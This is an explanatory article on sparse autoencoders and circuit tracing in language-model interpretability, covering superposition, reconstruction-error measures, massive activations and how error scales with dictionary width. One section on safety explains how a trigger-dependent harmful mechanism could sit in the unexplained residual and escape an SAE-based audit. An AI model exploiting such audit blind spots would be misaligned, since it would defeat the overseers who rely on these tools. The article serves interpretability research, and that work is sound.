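# How the number of features and the unexplained residual grow as language models scale

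## Features, dictionaries and the part they leave unexplained

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what happens in between. They study activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. The length of such a vector, written d, is below 5,000 in mid-sized open models such as Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone with access to the model's weights can print these numbers, but they are unlabelled. Researchers therefore try to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components from a long list, called a dictionary, in the hope that a person can understand each component on its own. This partly works, but every dictionary so far has left a remainder, and researchers are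 still working out how large it is, what it contains and how it changes as models grow.

### Features as directions

Neurons, the individual coordinates of a layer, are convenient but mostly unsuitable units for analyzing language models, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are properties of the input that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, seemed too loose because it would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of the features "cat" and "car". The second, a property that humans understand, seemed too strict because a network that predicts protein structure might represent chemistry that nobody has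 described yet. They tentatively settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. The number of features in a model is therefore also loosely defined.

The standard account of how a model stores features is the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength:

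x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues argue that networks have reason to represent features this way because they consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a neuron in the next layer can read a feature off a direction in a single step.

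Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that the hypothesis combines two separate claims, that features add and scale like vectors and that each feature takes up exactly one dimension. The second claim has apparent exceptions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, and "onion-like" features in synthetic recurrent networks that fit into no linear subspace. Olah thought most interpretability work could accommodate circular features with little change, but nearly all of it would need to be reconsidered if features did not add and scale like vectors. Circular features still make counting difficult, because each can be described as a single two-dimensional feature or a continuum of one-dimensional ones.

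### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model gave every feature its own perpendicular direction, it could represent at most d features, and the search for them would be short. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the end. The network stored more features when each was active less often. When all features were active most of the time, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions.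 At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple example with three features in a plane. Their directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, reading the activation along each direction gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct values of 2, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active together, each with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU returns half the true strength for both. If all three are active with strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one with no active features.

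Superposition therefore works only if such collisions are rare. If each of the three features is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on about three inputs in ten thousand. If each is active half the time, collisions occur on half of all inputs and the scheme is useless. The nonlinear step matters as well. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one dimension, each switched on with probability p. They calculate that a ReLU readout misses a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 1% when p is 0.01, while the best linear readout misses half however rare the features are.

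The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, so a space with thousands of dimensions contains a vast number of them, though other limits restrict how many a model can use. It is less settled how far the toy results carry over to real models, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise. Polysemantic neurons first suggested that models represent more features than they have dimensions, but they are weak evidence by themselves. If two perpendicular features aligned with two neurons are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the features are still perpendicular.

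### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a very large set, an algorithm might recover those directions from activations alone. Researchers usually attempt this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a whole corpus touches on a vast number of concepts but any one passage contains only a handful, so the SAE's code should be wide and mostly zeros.

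An SAE is a small separate network. Researchers run text through the language model, the subject model, store the activations from one chosen place, and train the SAE on them. That place is often the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. (The name has no connection with the residual defined below.) For an activation x the SAE computes

z = σ(Ux + b)  and  x̂ = Dz + c

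The first formula is the encoder. The matrix U has one row for each dictionary entry, and each row gives one score for x. The vector b contains offsets. The function σ sets most scores to zero, leaving the sparse code z. Each entry of the dictionary, and of z, is called a latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses this term to distinguish what the SAE learns from the features the model supposedly has. The second formula is the decoder. Column i of D is the direction of latent i, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their values in z, plus a constant c.

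Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss, usually the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a weight λ times a penalty for using many latents. The two terms conflict because using more latents nearly always improves the reconstruction. The natural penalty would be the number of nonzero entries in z, but this number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. Early SAEs instead used a ReLU for σ and penalised the sum of the values in z, known as the L1 penalty. The SAE can lower this penalty by shrinking every value while keeping the same latents active, which makes reconstructions systematically too small.

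In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided the penalty by using TopK, which keeps only the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. They trained on reconstruction error alone. Because the researcher fixes k in advance, every token gets the same number of latents, whether its content is simple or complicated.

JumpReLU SAEs let the number of active latents vary between activations. Each latent has its own threshold; a score above it passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these SAEs with a direct penalty on the number of active latents. Shifting a threshold slightly usually doesn't change the loss on a single activation, so the gradient is zero. It does change the average loss over many activations, because some scores lie close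 to the threshold, and the training method estimates the gradient from those scores. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity, and often slightly better.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict a sublayer's output from its input rather than to reconstruct an activation. It therefore approximates the sublayer's computation.

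### Width, sparsity, residual and FVU in one example

Four quantities describe how an SAE performs. Width, n, is the number of latents in the dictionary. The sparsity level is the number of latents active on one token, written k when the researcher fixes it and L0 when it is an average. The residual, x − x̂, is the part of the activation x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared length of the residual divided by the variance of the activations. That variance is the mean squared error from always guessing the average activation.

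Take an invented model with d = 4 and a token whose activation is x = (3, 3, 1, 1). The dictionary has six latents, so n = 6. To keep the sums short, let the offsets be zero and let each latent's score be the dot product of x with that latent's direction. A TopK rule with k = 2 then gives:

| Latent | Direction (length one) | Score | Value kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
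| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 0 |

The sparsity level is 2. The reconstruction is (3, 3, 0, 0), and the residual is (0, 0, 1, 1), with squared length 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose the average activation is zero and this token is typical. The variance then equals the squared length of x, 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20, so the FVU is 2/20, or 10%. With real models, researchers average the numerator and denominator over many tokens before dividing; Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

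The 10% depends on the set-up. A JumpReLU with every threshold at 2 keeps the same two latents and gives the same figure. With an L1 penalty of λ = 2, latents 1 and 2 each take the value 2, which minimises (3 − z)² + 2z; the residual grows to (1, 1, 1, 1) and the FVU doubles to 20%. Raising k to 4 brings the error to zero, but four latents are no simpler than the four numbers they describe. Adding a seventh latent along the diagonal (0, 0, 1, 1) would also bring the error to zero, with k = 3, and if the model has a feature in that direction, the wider dictionary has found it.

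### Features, latents and the latents a given error requires

An even wider dictionary could include a latent that points exactly along (3, 3, 1, 1). That latent alone would reconstruct the activation perfectly without separating it into its parts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 can assign a latent to every possible activation and reach zero error without having any structure. Good reconstruction at a large width therefore doesn't prove that the latents match features, and three easily confused numbers need separate names.

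If features are definite things, a model has a definite number of them, but nobody has observed that number directly. Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to about a million, a 64-fold range for the same activations. Their whole collection has more than 30 million latents across more than 400 SAEs, and they warn that many probably overlap. Width also includes dead latents, which Gao and colleagues define as those that don't activate for 10 million tokens. They report that an earlier 34-million-latent dictionary had only 12 million live latents, while 7% of the latents in their own 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 were dead. A single feature can also occupy several latents once a dictionary is wide enough to split it.

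Researchers can measure how many latents a dictionary needs to reach a given error without knowing what any latent means. They fix a target, say an FVU of 10% at k = 32, and widen the dictionary until it reaches that target. The number depends on k, the training method and the measure of error as well as on the model. Gao and colleagues compared this number across subject models of increasing size. When it rises from one model to the next, the larger model may have more features. It may also have the same features with more of them active on each token, which a fixed k penalises, or more structure that no short sum of directions fits.

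### Why the residual matters for safety

Lieberum and colleagues list debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents among the hopes for SAEs. But an auditor who inspects a dictionary's latents sees only the reconstruction x̂, while the model computes with the full activation x. A harmful mechanism, such as one that responds only to a rare trigger, could lie in the difference, and the audit would miss it. A low FVU is only limited reassurance, because FVU weights each part of an activation by its size, regardless of its effect on behaviour. The problem is most serious when auditors are looking for dangers nobody has anticipated, which is also where SAEs have most to offer. Peng and colleagues argue that simpler methods are better at detecting known concepts, and that the strength of SAEs is in discovering unknown ones. An auditor can detect a known danger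 by training a classifier on the whole activation, including the residual, but has to rely on the dictionary to find an unknown one. If the unknown danger lies in the residual, the auditor would miss it.

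## How the unexplained part is measured

Researchers report the unexplained part of a model in several units that can't be converted into one another. Shi and colleagues collected published figures for dark matter, the term for what current dictionaries leave out. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. For an 18-layer language model, 39% of the influence in a graph of the computation ran through error terms. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The first figure is a share of squared length, the second of weighted paths and the third of prompts, so readers can't use them to rank the three models. Another common measure is how much worse a model predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction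 replaces its activations.

### Variance in total and outside one direction

Because FVU weights the parts of an activation by size, it can be misleading when one direction has most of the variance, as happens in many language models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is massive activations, values far larger than the rest that appear in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early layers produce these values, which can be almost independent of the text and make later layers attend to those tokens.

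In the earlier invented example, the reconstruction of the activation (3, 3, 1, 1) left a residual of squared length 2 out of a variance of 20, so the FVU was 10%. If we add a fifth coordinate that is 30 on half of all tokens and −30 on the other half, and the SAE uses one more latent to reproduce it exactly, the residual doesn't change but the variance rises to 920. The FVU falls to 0.2%, even though the SAE explains the original four coordinates no better than before.

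Delisle and Tan separate the two parts. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The error along PC1 is perpendicular to the error in the other directions, so their squared lengths add, and

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

Here FVU_PC1 is the squared error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1, and FVU_content is the same ratio for everything outside PC1. SAEs reproduce PC1 so well that error along it makes up less than 0.3% of the total error. The first term is therefore negligible, and FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁). In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888%, so FVU_content is about 890 times FVU_total. The SAEs leave 0.037% of all variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside PC1.

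The table gives results for five of the models. The last column shows how much each model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Subject model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
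| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Delisle and Tan report total FVU and content FVU for nine models. Qwen-2.5-7B has the best-explained activations of the nine by total FVU but the worst by content FVU. Gemma-2-9B is the worst by total FVU and in the middle by content FVU.

The unexplained share of content variance is high partly because the dictionaries are small, with four latents per activation dimension and 64 active on each token. A wider dictionary would leave less unexplained. Even these small dictionaries do considerably better than a simple alternative. When Delisle and Tan described Qwen's activations with the 64 best principal components for each token, 47% of the content variance remained unexplained, compared with 32% for the SAE on the same data. "Content" is only a label for the variance outside PC1. The model uses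 the signal along PC1 to direct attention, and nobody has shown that all the variance outside it is meaningful.

The size of the distortion depends on choices that papers often mention only briefly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations occur mainly on the first token of each text, and leaving that token out cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same step leaves it at 99.7%. Normalization also affects the distortion. OpenAI's published GPT-2 dictionaries work on activations that Gao and colleagues centred and rescaled to unit length. For one of these dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU in the original space but only 1.03 times in the rescaled one. Among other public dictionaries, the median ratio was close to 1 for Google's Gemma Scope, 2.1 for its successor Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's developers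 had removed extreme activations before training. When Delisle and Tan applied a similar filter, removing about 0.8% of activations, the ratio fell to about 1.03 in the layers they tested. FVU figures from two papers are comparable only if both made the same choices about tokens and scaling.

Massive activations also affect what an SAE learns. Many different sets of latents can add up to the same PC1 component, and nothing in a TopK SAE favors one set over another, so different training runs learn different sets. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged predictions had no counterpart in a second run. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B had directions partly aligned with PC1.

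Delisle and Tan's remedy, bypass, subtracts the PC1 component, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back to the output. In Qwen-2.5-7B this cut content FVU from 33% to 22%. In the other eight models it cut content FVU by at most 5% of its value, so most of their content error has some other cause. They also tried whitening, which rescales the directions to similar variance before training. In Qwen, whitening lowered content error by 39% but raised total error to 2.4 times its earlier value, so measuring only total error would have missed the improvement.

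### Loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation

To test whether the missing part affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the activation x at one layer with the reconstruction x̂ as the model processes text, then run the later layers from there. They measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. For each token, this loss, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

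The loss column in the table does not match either FVU column. GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B have almost the same value in the loss column, although their total FVUs differ by a factor of 15. Pythia-6.9B's value is twice Qwen-2.5-7B's, although Pythia has less unexplained content variance. The models split text into tokens differently, so their losses are not strictly comparable, but gaps this large are hard to explain by tokenization alone.

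A rise of 0.1 nats is hard to judge by itself, and many papers therefore report the fraction of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's ordinary loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss with the activation set to zero. Gao and colleagues calculated a score of 98.2% for their SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also found that GPT-4 running on the reconstruction had the same loss as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would have.

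Both numbers describe the same rise in loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's loss is 2 nats and that zeroing the residual stream at one layer raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% means that using the SAE's reconstruction instead raises the loss by 1.8% of that 10-nat increase, or 0.18 nats. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed. Compute is a much stricter measure. A language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so even a rise that is tiny compared with the effect of zeroing can leave the model no better than one trained with a small fraction of the compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because even very poor explanations of behaviour can score high against zero-ablation.

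The 10% is not the share of GPT-4 that the SAE explains, because compute isn't proportional to knowledge or skill and the experiment replaced the activation at only one layer. The score also depends on the baseline. Shi and colleagues note that some studies replace the activation with its average instead of zero, and that scores on the two baselines are not comparable. In the invented example, if using the average raised the loss to 7 nats instead of 12, the same SAE would score 96.4%.

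Cross-entropy can also miss changes, since it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If the model gives that token a 40% probability both before and after the replacement, the loss is the same, even if the most probable wrong token has changed. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution of predictions before and after. Gao and colleagues used both measures.

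Within one family of SAEs, squared error predicts both the KL divergence and the rise in loss. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law for each when they varied only the width and held sparsity fixed. But the relation depends on the design. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions, and the trend no longer held when the researchers changed k after training.

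A direction's variance may not reflect its effect on the model's output, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the direction of highest variance had no functional effect after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

Shi and colleagues also review contrary evidence from a 2026 report by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who estimated how small changes in an activation affect the probability of each token in the vocabulary and used these estimates to derive a set of directions. The best 16 directions captured a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance of vectors that represented concepts. When the researchers swapped this small component for that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs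 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. The report is self-published and concerns proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. If the result holds more widely, a dictionary could have a low FVU and still miss the component that matters most for the output. Nobody has yet tested whether SAE reconstructions preserve this component.

### Errors of the SAE compared with random errors

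In 2024 Gurnee tested whether an SAE's error affects a model's predictions more than its size would suggest. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the predictions much more than the random points did. Engels and colleagues, who later split the residual into linear and nonlinear parts, cite this as evidence that SAE errors are "pathological". On that reading, the errors fall along directions that the model relies on, and FVU understates what is missing.

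The result depends on how the random vectors are chosen. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, whereas real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used random vectors r with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They moved the original activation x towards such a vector, along r − x. Because r − x includes −x, the step partly erases the original activation, which has a large effect by itself.

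Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed the flaw by drawing two such vectors and moving along r₁ − r₂. They repeated Gurnee's experiment on about two million tokens and confirmed that reconstructions do more damage than evenly random errors. The difference mostly disappeared when they compared reconstructions with the new baseline instead. The two kinds of error had nearly the same effect at layer 6, but the match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

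Their reply removes the reason for thinking that SAE errors are unusually harmful, at least in one small model. An SAE error does about as much damage as a random error that follows the activations' own pattern of variation. Both do more damage than noise of the same length spread evenly over all directions, so treating the residual as such noise underestimates its effect.

The same experiments included end-to-end SAEs, which other researchers had trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These typically have a high squared error, so they leave a lot unexplained as measured by FVU, but their KL divergence is low, which means they change the model's predictions relatively little.

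### Error nodes in circuit graphs

FVU and loss both measure the unexplained part at one place in the model. Circuit tracing follows a computation across layers and represents the unexplained part as error nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace a model's MLPs, the sublayers that process each token position separately. Each of the transcoder's latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

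Replacing every MLP in the 18-layer model left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the score. With the MLPs replaced, the error at each layer feeds into the next, and small errors add up.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore added back, at each layer, the exact difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's version of it. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that the match holds only for the given input, because the corrections are different for every input. Since the corrections guarantee the match, it doesn't prove that the two models work in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models, the effects were fairly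 similar one layer later but became less similar over subsequent layers.

An attribution graph shows the repaired computation. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active latents, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs, and its edges are the linear effects of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an output back to an error node learns that something unexplained contributed but can't trace it any further.

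Two scores summarize how much of a graph depends on error nodes, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through latents. It is the stricter score because a single error node disqualifies a path.

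For transcoders with 10 million latents on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues reported:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The large gap in replacement scores comes mostly from path length, since the two types of transcoder leave nearly the same share of the input unexplained at each step. If 80% of the input at each step is free of error, a path of 2.3 steps has a chance of about 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, of avoiding error nodes altogether. For the separate transcoders, the same rough calculation gives 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. Both results are close to the measured scores.

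Shorter paths may not be a real improvement. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the counterpart of Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain consisting entirely of "Copenhagen" latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it misdescribes the model if the model really does rebuild the signal layer by layer. In that case, a better replacement score could accompany a less faithful description of the model.

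The 18-layer model also allows a direct comparison of the measures, because all of these figures come from the same cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained by normalized squared error, 20% of the weighted inputs by completeness and 39% of the paths by replacement, and it changed the top prediction on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed at the values that the original model computed, so the graphs don't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. No error node represents that gap, so even the graph scores omit it.

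Later graph scores are higher, but they come from different models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The same transcoders explain only 70% to 80% of the variance, less than Anthropic's did on the 18-layer model. The ranking therefore reverses with the measure here too, although differences in models and prompts may account for part of the reversal. The choice of prompts does affect the scores. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, both scores rose with conversation length across 300 test conversations of two, four and six turns. One possible reason is that longer conversations spread the computation over more latents, but the paper leaves the question to future work.

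### Near-random dictionaries that score well

Every measure so far counts whatever the dictionary reconstructs as explained. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much the learned directions contribute to an SAE's scores. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping part of each one at or near its random starting values. In one version they froze the decoder's directions, in another they let those directions move only slightly, and in a third they froze the encoder.

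Some of these crippled SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones. In one common test, a language model predicts when a latent will be active from a short description of it. Shi and colleagues quote a score of 0.87 for a dictionary with frozen random directions, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. Reconstruction was a more reliable way to tell the two apart. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and versions. They were significantly better in 21 comparisons at letting a researcher read a named concept from a single latent, and in 20 at changing the model's behaviour through edits to latents. Each comparison used only three training runs per side, so the lack of a significant difference may just reflect too little data.

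Explained variance therefore does respond to learning, which is a point in favour of FVU. But a convincing description of a latent is weak evidence that the model has a feature in that direction, since latents with close to random directions can have convincing descriptions too. Shi and colleagues cite a more demanding test on a known circuit, where the researcher had to steer the model's answer by editing only a few latents. A dictionary with frozen directions did markedly worse on this test than trained ones.

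## How reconstruction error falls as a dictionary grows

A wider dictionary leaves less of each activation unexplained, but each small gain takes many more latents. In GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the part of the error that added latents can remove follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to n^−a, where n is the dictionary's width. The exponent a ranges from about 0.16 to 0.28, depending on how many latents are active on each token, so doubling the width removes between 11% and 18% of that part of the error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that such a law would arise if feature frequencies followed a power law and each added latent captured the next most common feature.

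### Training to a compute budget or to convergence

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on activations from GPT-4's residual stream, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They ran the model on 64-token passages, then centred and rescaled the activations as they did for GPT-2. They report error as the FVU of the rescaled activations. TopK suits this experiment because it keeps the number of active latents fixed as the width changes.

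The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to its width times the number of training tokens. A fixed budget can pay for a wide dictionary trained briefly or a narrow one trained for longer. Developers of language models usually look for the combination that gives the lowest loss for the budget, whether or not the model could still improve with more training. Gao and colleagues did the same for SAEs and fitted the lowest errors with

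L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^−0.084

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives an error of 24%. Nine points of that are a constant that more compute would not remove, and halving the other fifteen would take nearly 4,000 times the compute. The smallest SAEs did not follow the trend.

Gao and colleagues doubted that SAEs should be trained to reach the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. That target is sensible for a language model, which people use for its predictions, but people use an SAE for its latents, and the reconstruction is only a means of learning them. The researchers therefore also trained SAEs to convergence, until the error had almost stopped falling, to estimate the best reconstruction the method can reach at each width regardless of compute.

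Wider dictionaries needed more tokens to converge, with the number growing as about n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, where n is the number of latents. By the GPT-4 figure, a dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, and about 45 times the compute, because processing each token also takes ten times as much. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue forever. If ten times as many latents share 4.5 times as many tokens, the average latent learns from fewer than half as many examples, and with further widening that number would approach zero. The best learning rate was about four times smaller for training to convergence than for training on a fixed budget. For practical use, Gao and colleagues favour a token budget between those used in these two approaches.

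### The joint law in width and sparsity

For SAEs trained to convergence, Gao and colleagues fitted a single formula in the width n and the number of active latents k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

| Constant | α | β_k | β_n | γ | ζ | η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted value | −0.50 | 0.26 | −0.017 | −0.042 | −1.32 | −0.085 |

The first exponential is the reducible error, which falls as the dictionary widens. The second does not contain n, so it is a floor, the error that would remain at any width if the fit held indefinitely. Gao and colleagues were surprised that including a floor substantially improved the fit, because they had seen no clear reason in advance for one to exist.

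Collecting the terms in ln n gives the width exponent, a = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k. Because γ is negative, the exponent rises with k, so extra width helps more when more latents may be active. For k = 32, ln k is 3.47, and the three parts of the formula are:

- width exponent: 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.47 ≈ 0.163
- factor in front of the power: exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47) ≈ 1.49
- floor: exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47) ≈ 0.20

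The law at this sparsity is therefore L ≈ 1.49 n^−0.163 + 0.20. At 16 million latents, n^−0.163 is about 0.067, so the reducible error is about 0.10 and the total about 0.30. The same calculation for other widths, and for k = 128, gives the following values, all of them arithmetic from the published fit rather than measurements:

| Width | Reducible error, k = 32 | Total error, k = 32 | Reducible error, k = 128 | Total error, k = 128 |
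| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 131 thousand | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Halving the reducible error requires widening the dictionary by a factor of 2^(1/a), which is about 71 at k = 32 and about 23 at k = 128. At k = 32, this would take a dictionary of 16 million latents to roughly 1.2 billion and lower the total error only from 30% to 25%. Training the wider dictionary would take about 1,100 times the compute if the number of training tokens kept growing as n^0.65.

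Increasing k, the number of latents active on each token, reduces the error much more easily than widening the dictionary. At 16 million latents, raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the total error from 30% to 23%. Reaching 23% at k = 32 would require a dictionary roughly a thousand times as wide. But at k = 128, the explanation of each token has four times as many parts for a person to make sense of.

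These figures are less certain than they look. The published constants are rounded, and rounding alone could put the factor of 71 between about 67 and 76. The SAEs in the plot of the joint law have widths in the tens to hundreds of thousands, so the values at 16 million and above appear to be extrapolations. The fit also describes only one layer of one model.

The formula applies only when k is small compared with the activation's dimension d. The error can reach zero once k equals d, as in the invented example with d = 4, but the formula still gives a floor of 12% at k = 10,000, which is more than the dimension of many models. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, several measures of the latents' quality had already begun to worsen at k = 512. Many latents at that setting were active on a large share of tokens, so the code was no longer sparse.

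### Why a lower error is not always a better explanation

When k stays fixed and n grows, the SAE has more ways to describe each activation. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 430 bits with a dictionary of 131,000 latents and about 650 bits with one of 16 million, so the description is about 50% longer even though the number of active latents is the same. Gao and colleagues therefore regard comparing errors across widths as unfair. The longer description would reduce the error somewhat even if the activations contained no features.

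Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Geometric Wall* that Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, which has no structure for a dictionary to find. The error still fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, which have the same dimension. A tenfold increase in width thus removes about 9% of the reducible error on noise and about 45% on real activations. Most of the gain on real activations must come from some kind of structure, but the comparison doesn't show whether the new latents match features.

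An SAE can also lower its loss by covering a multidimensional feature, such as a circle, with more and more narrow latents instead of finding rarer features. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single common feature took up most of the latents. They don't know whether this happens in real language models. When the simulated features also varied in strength, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped adding latents to each feature early.

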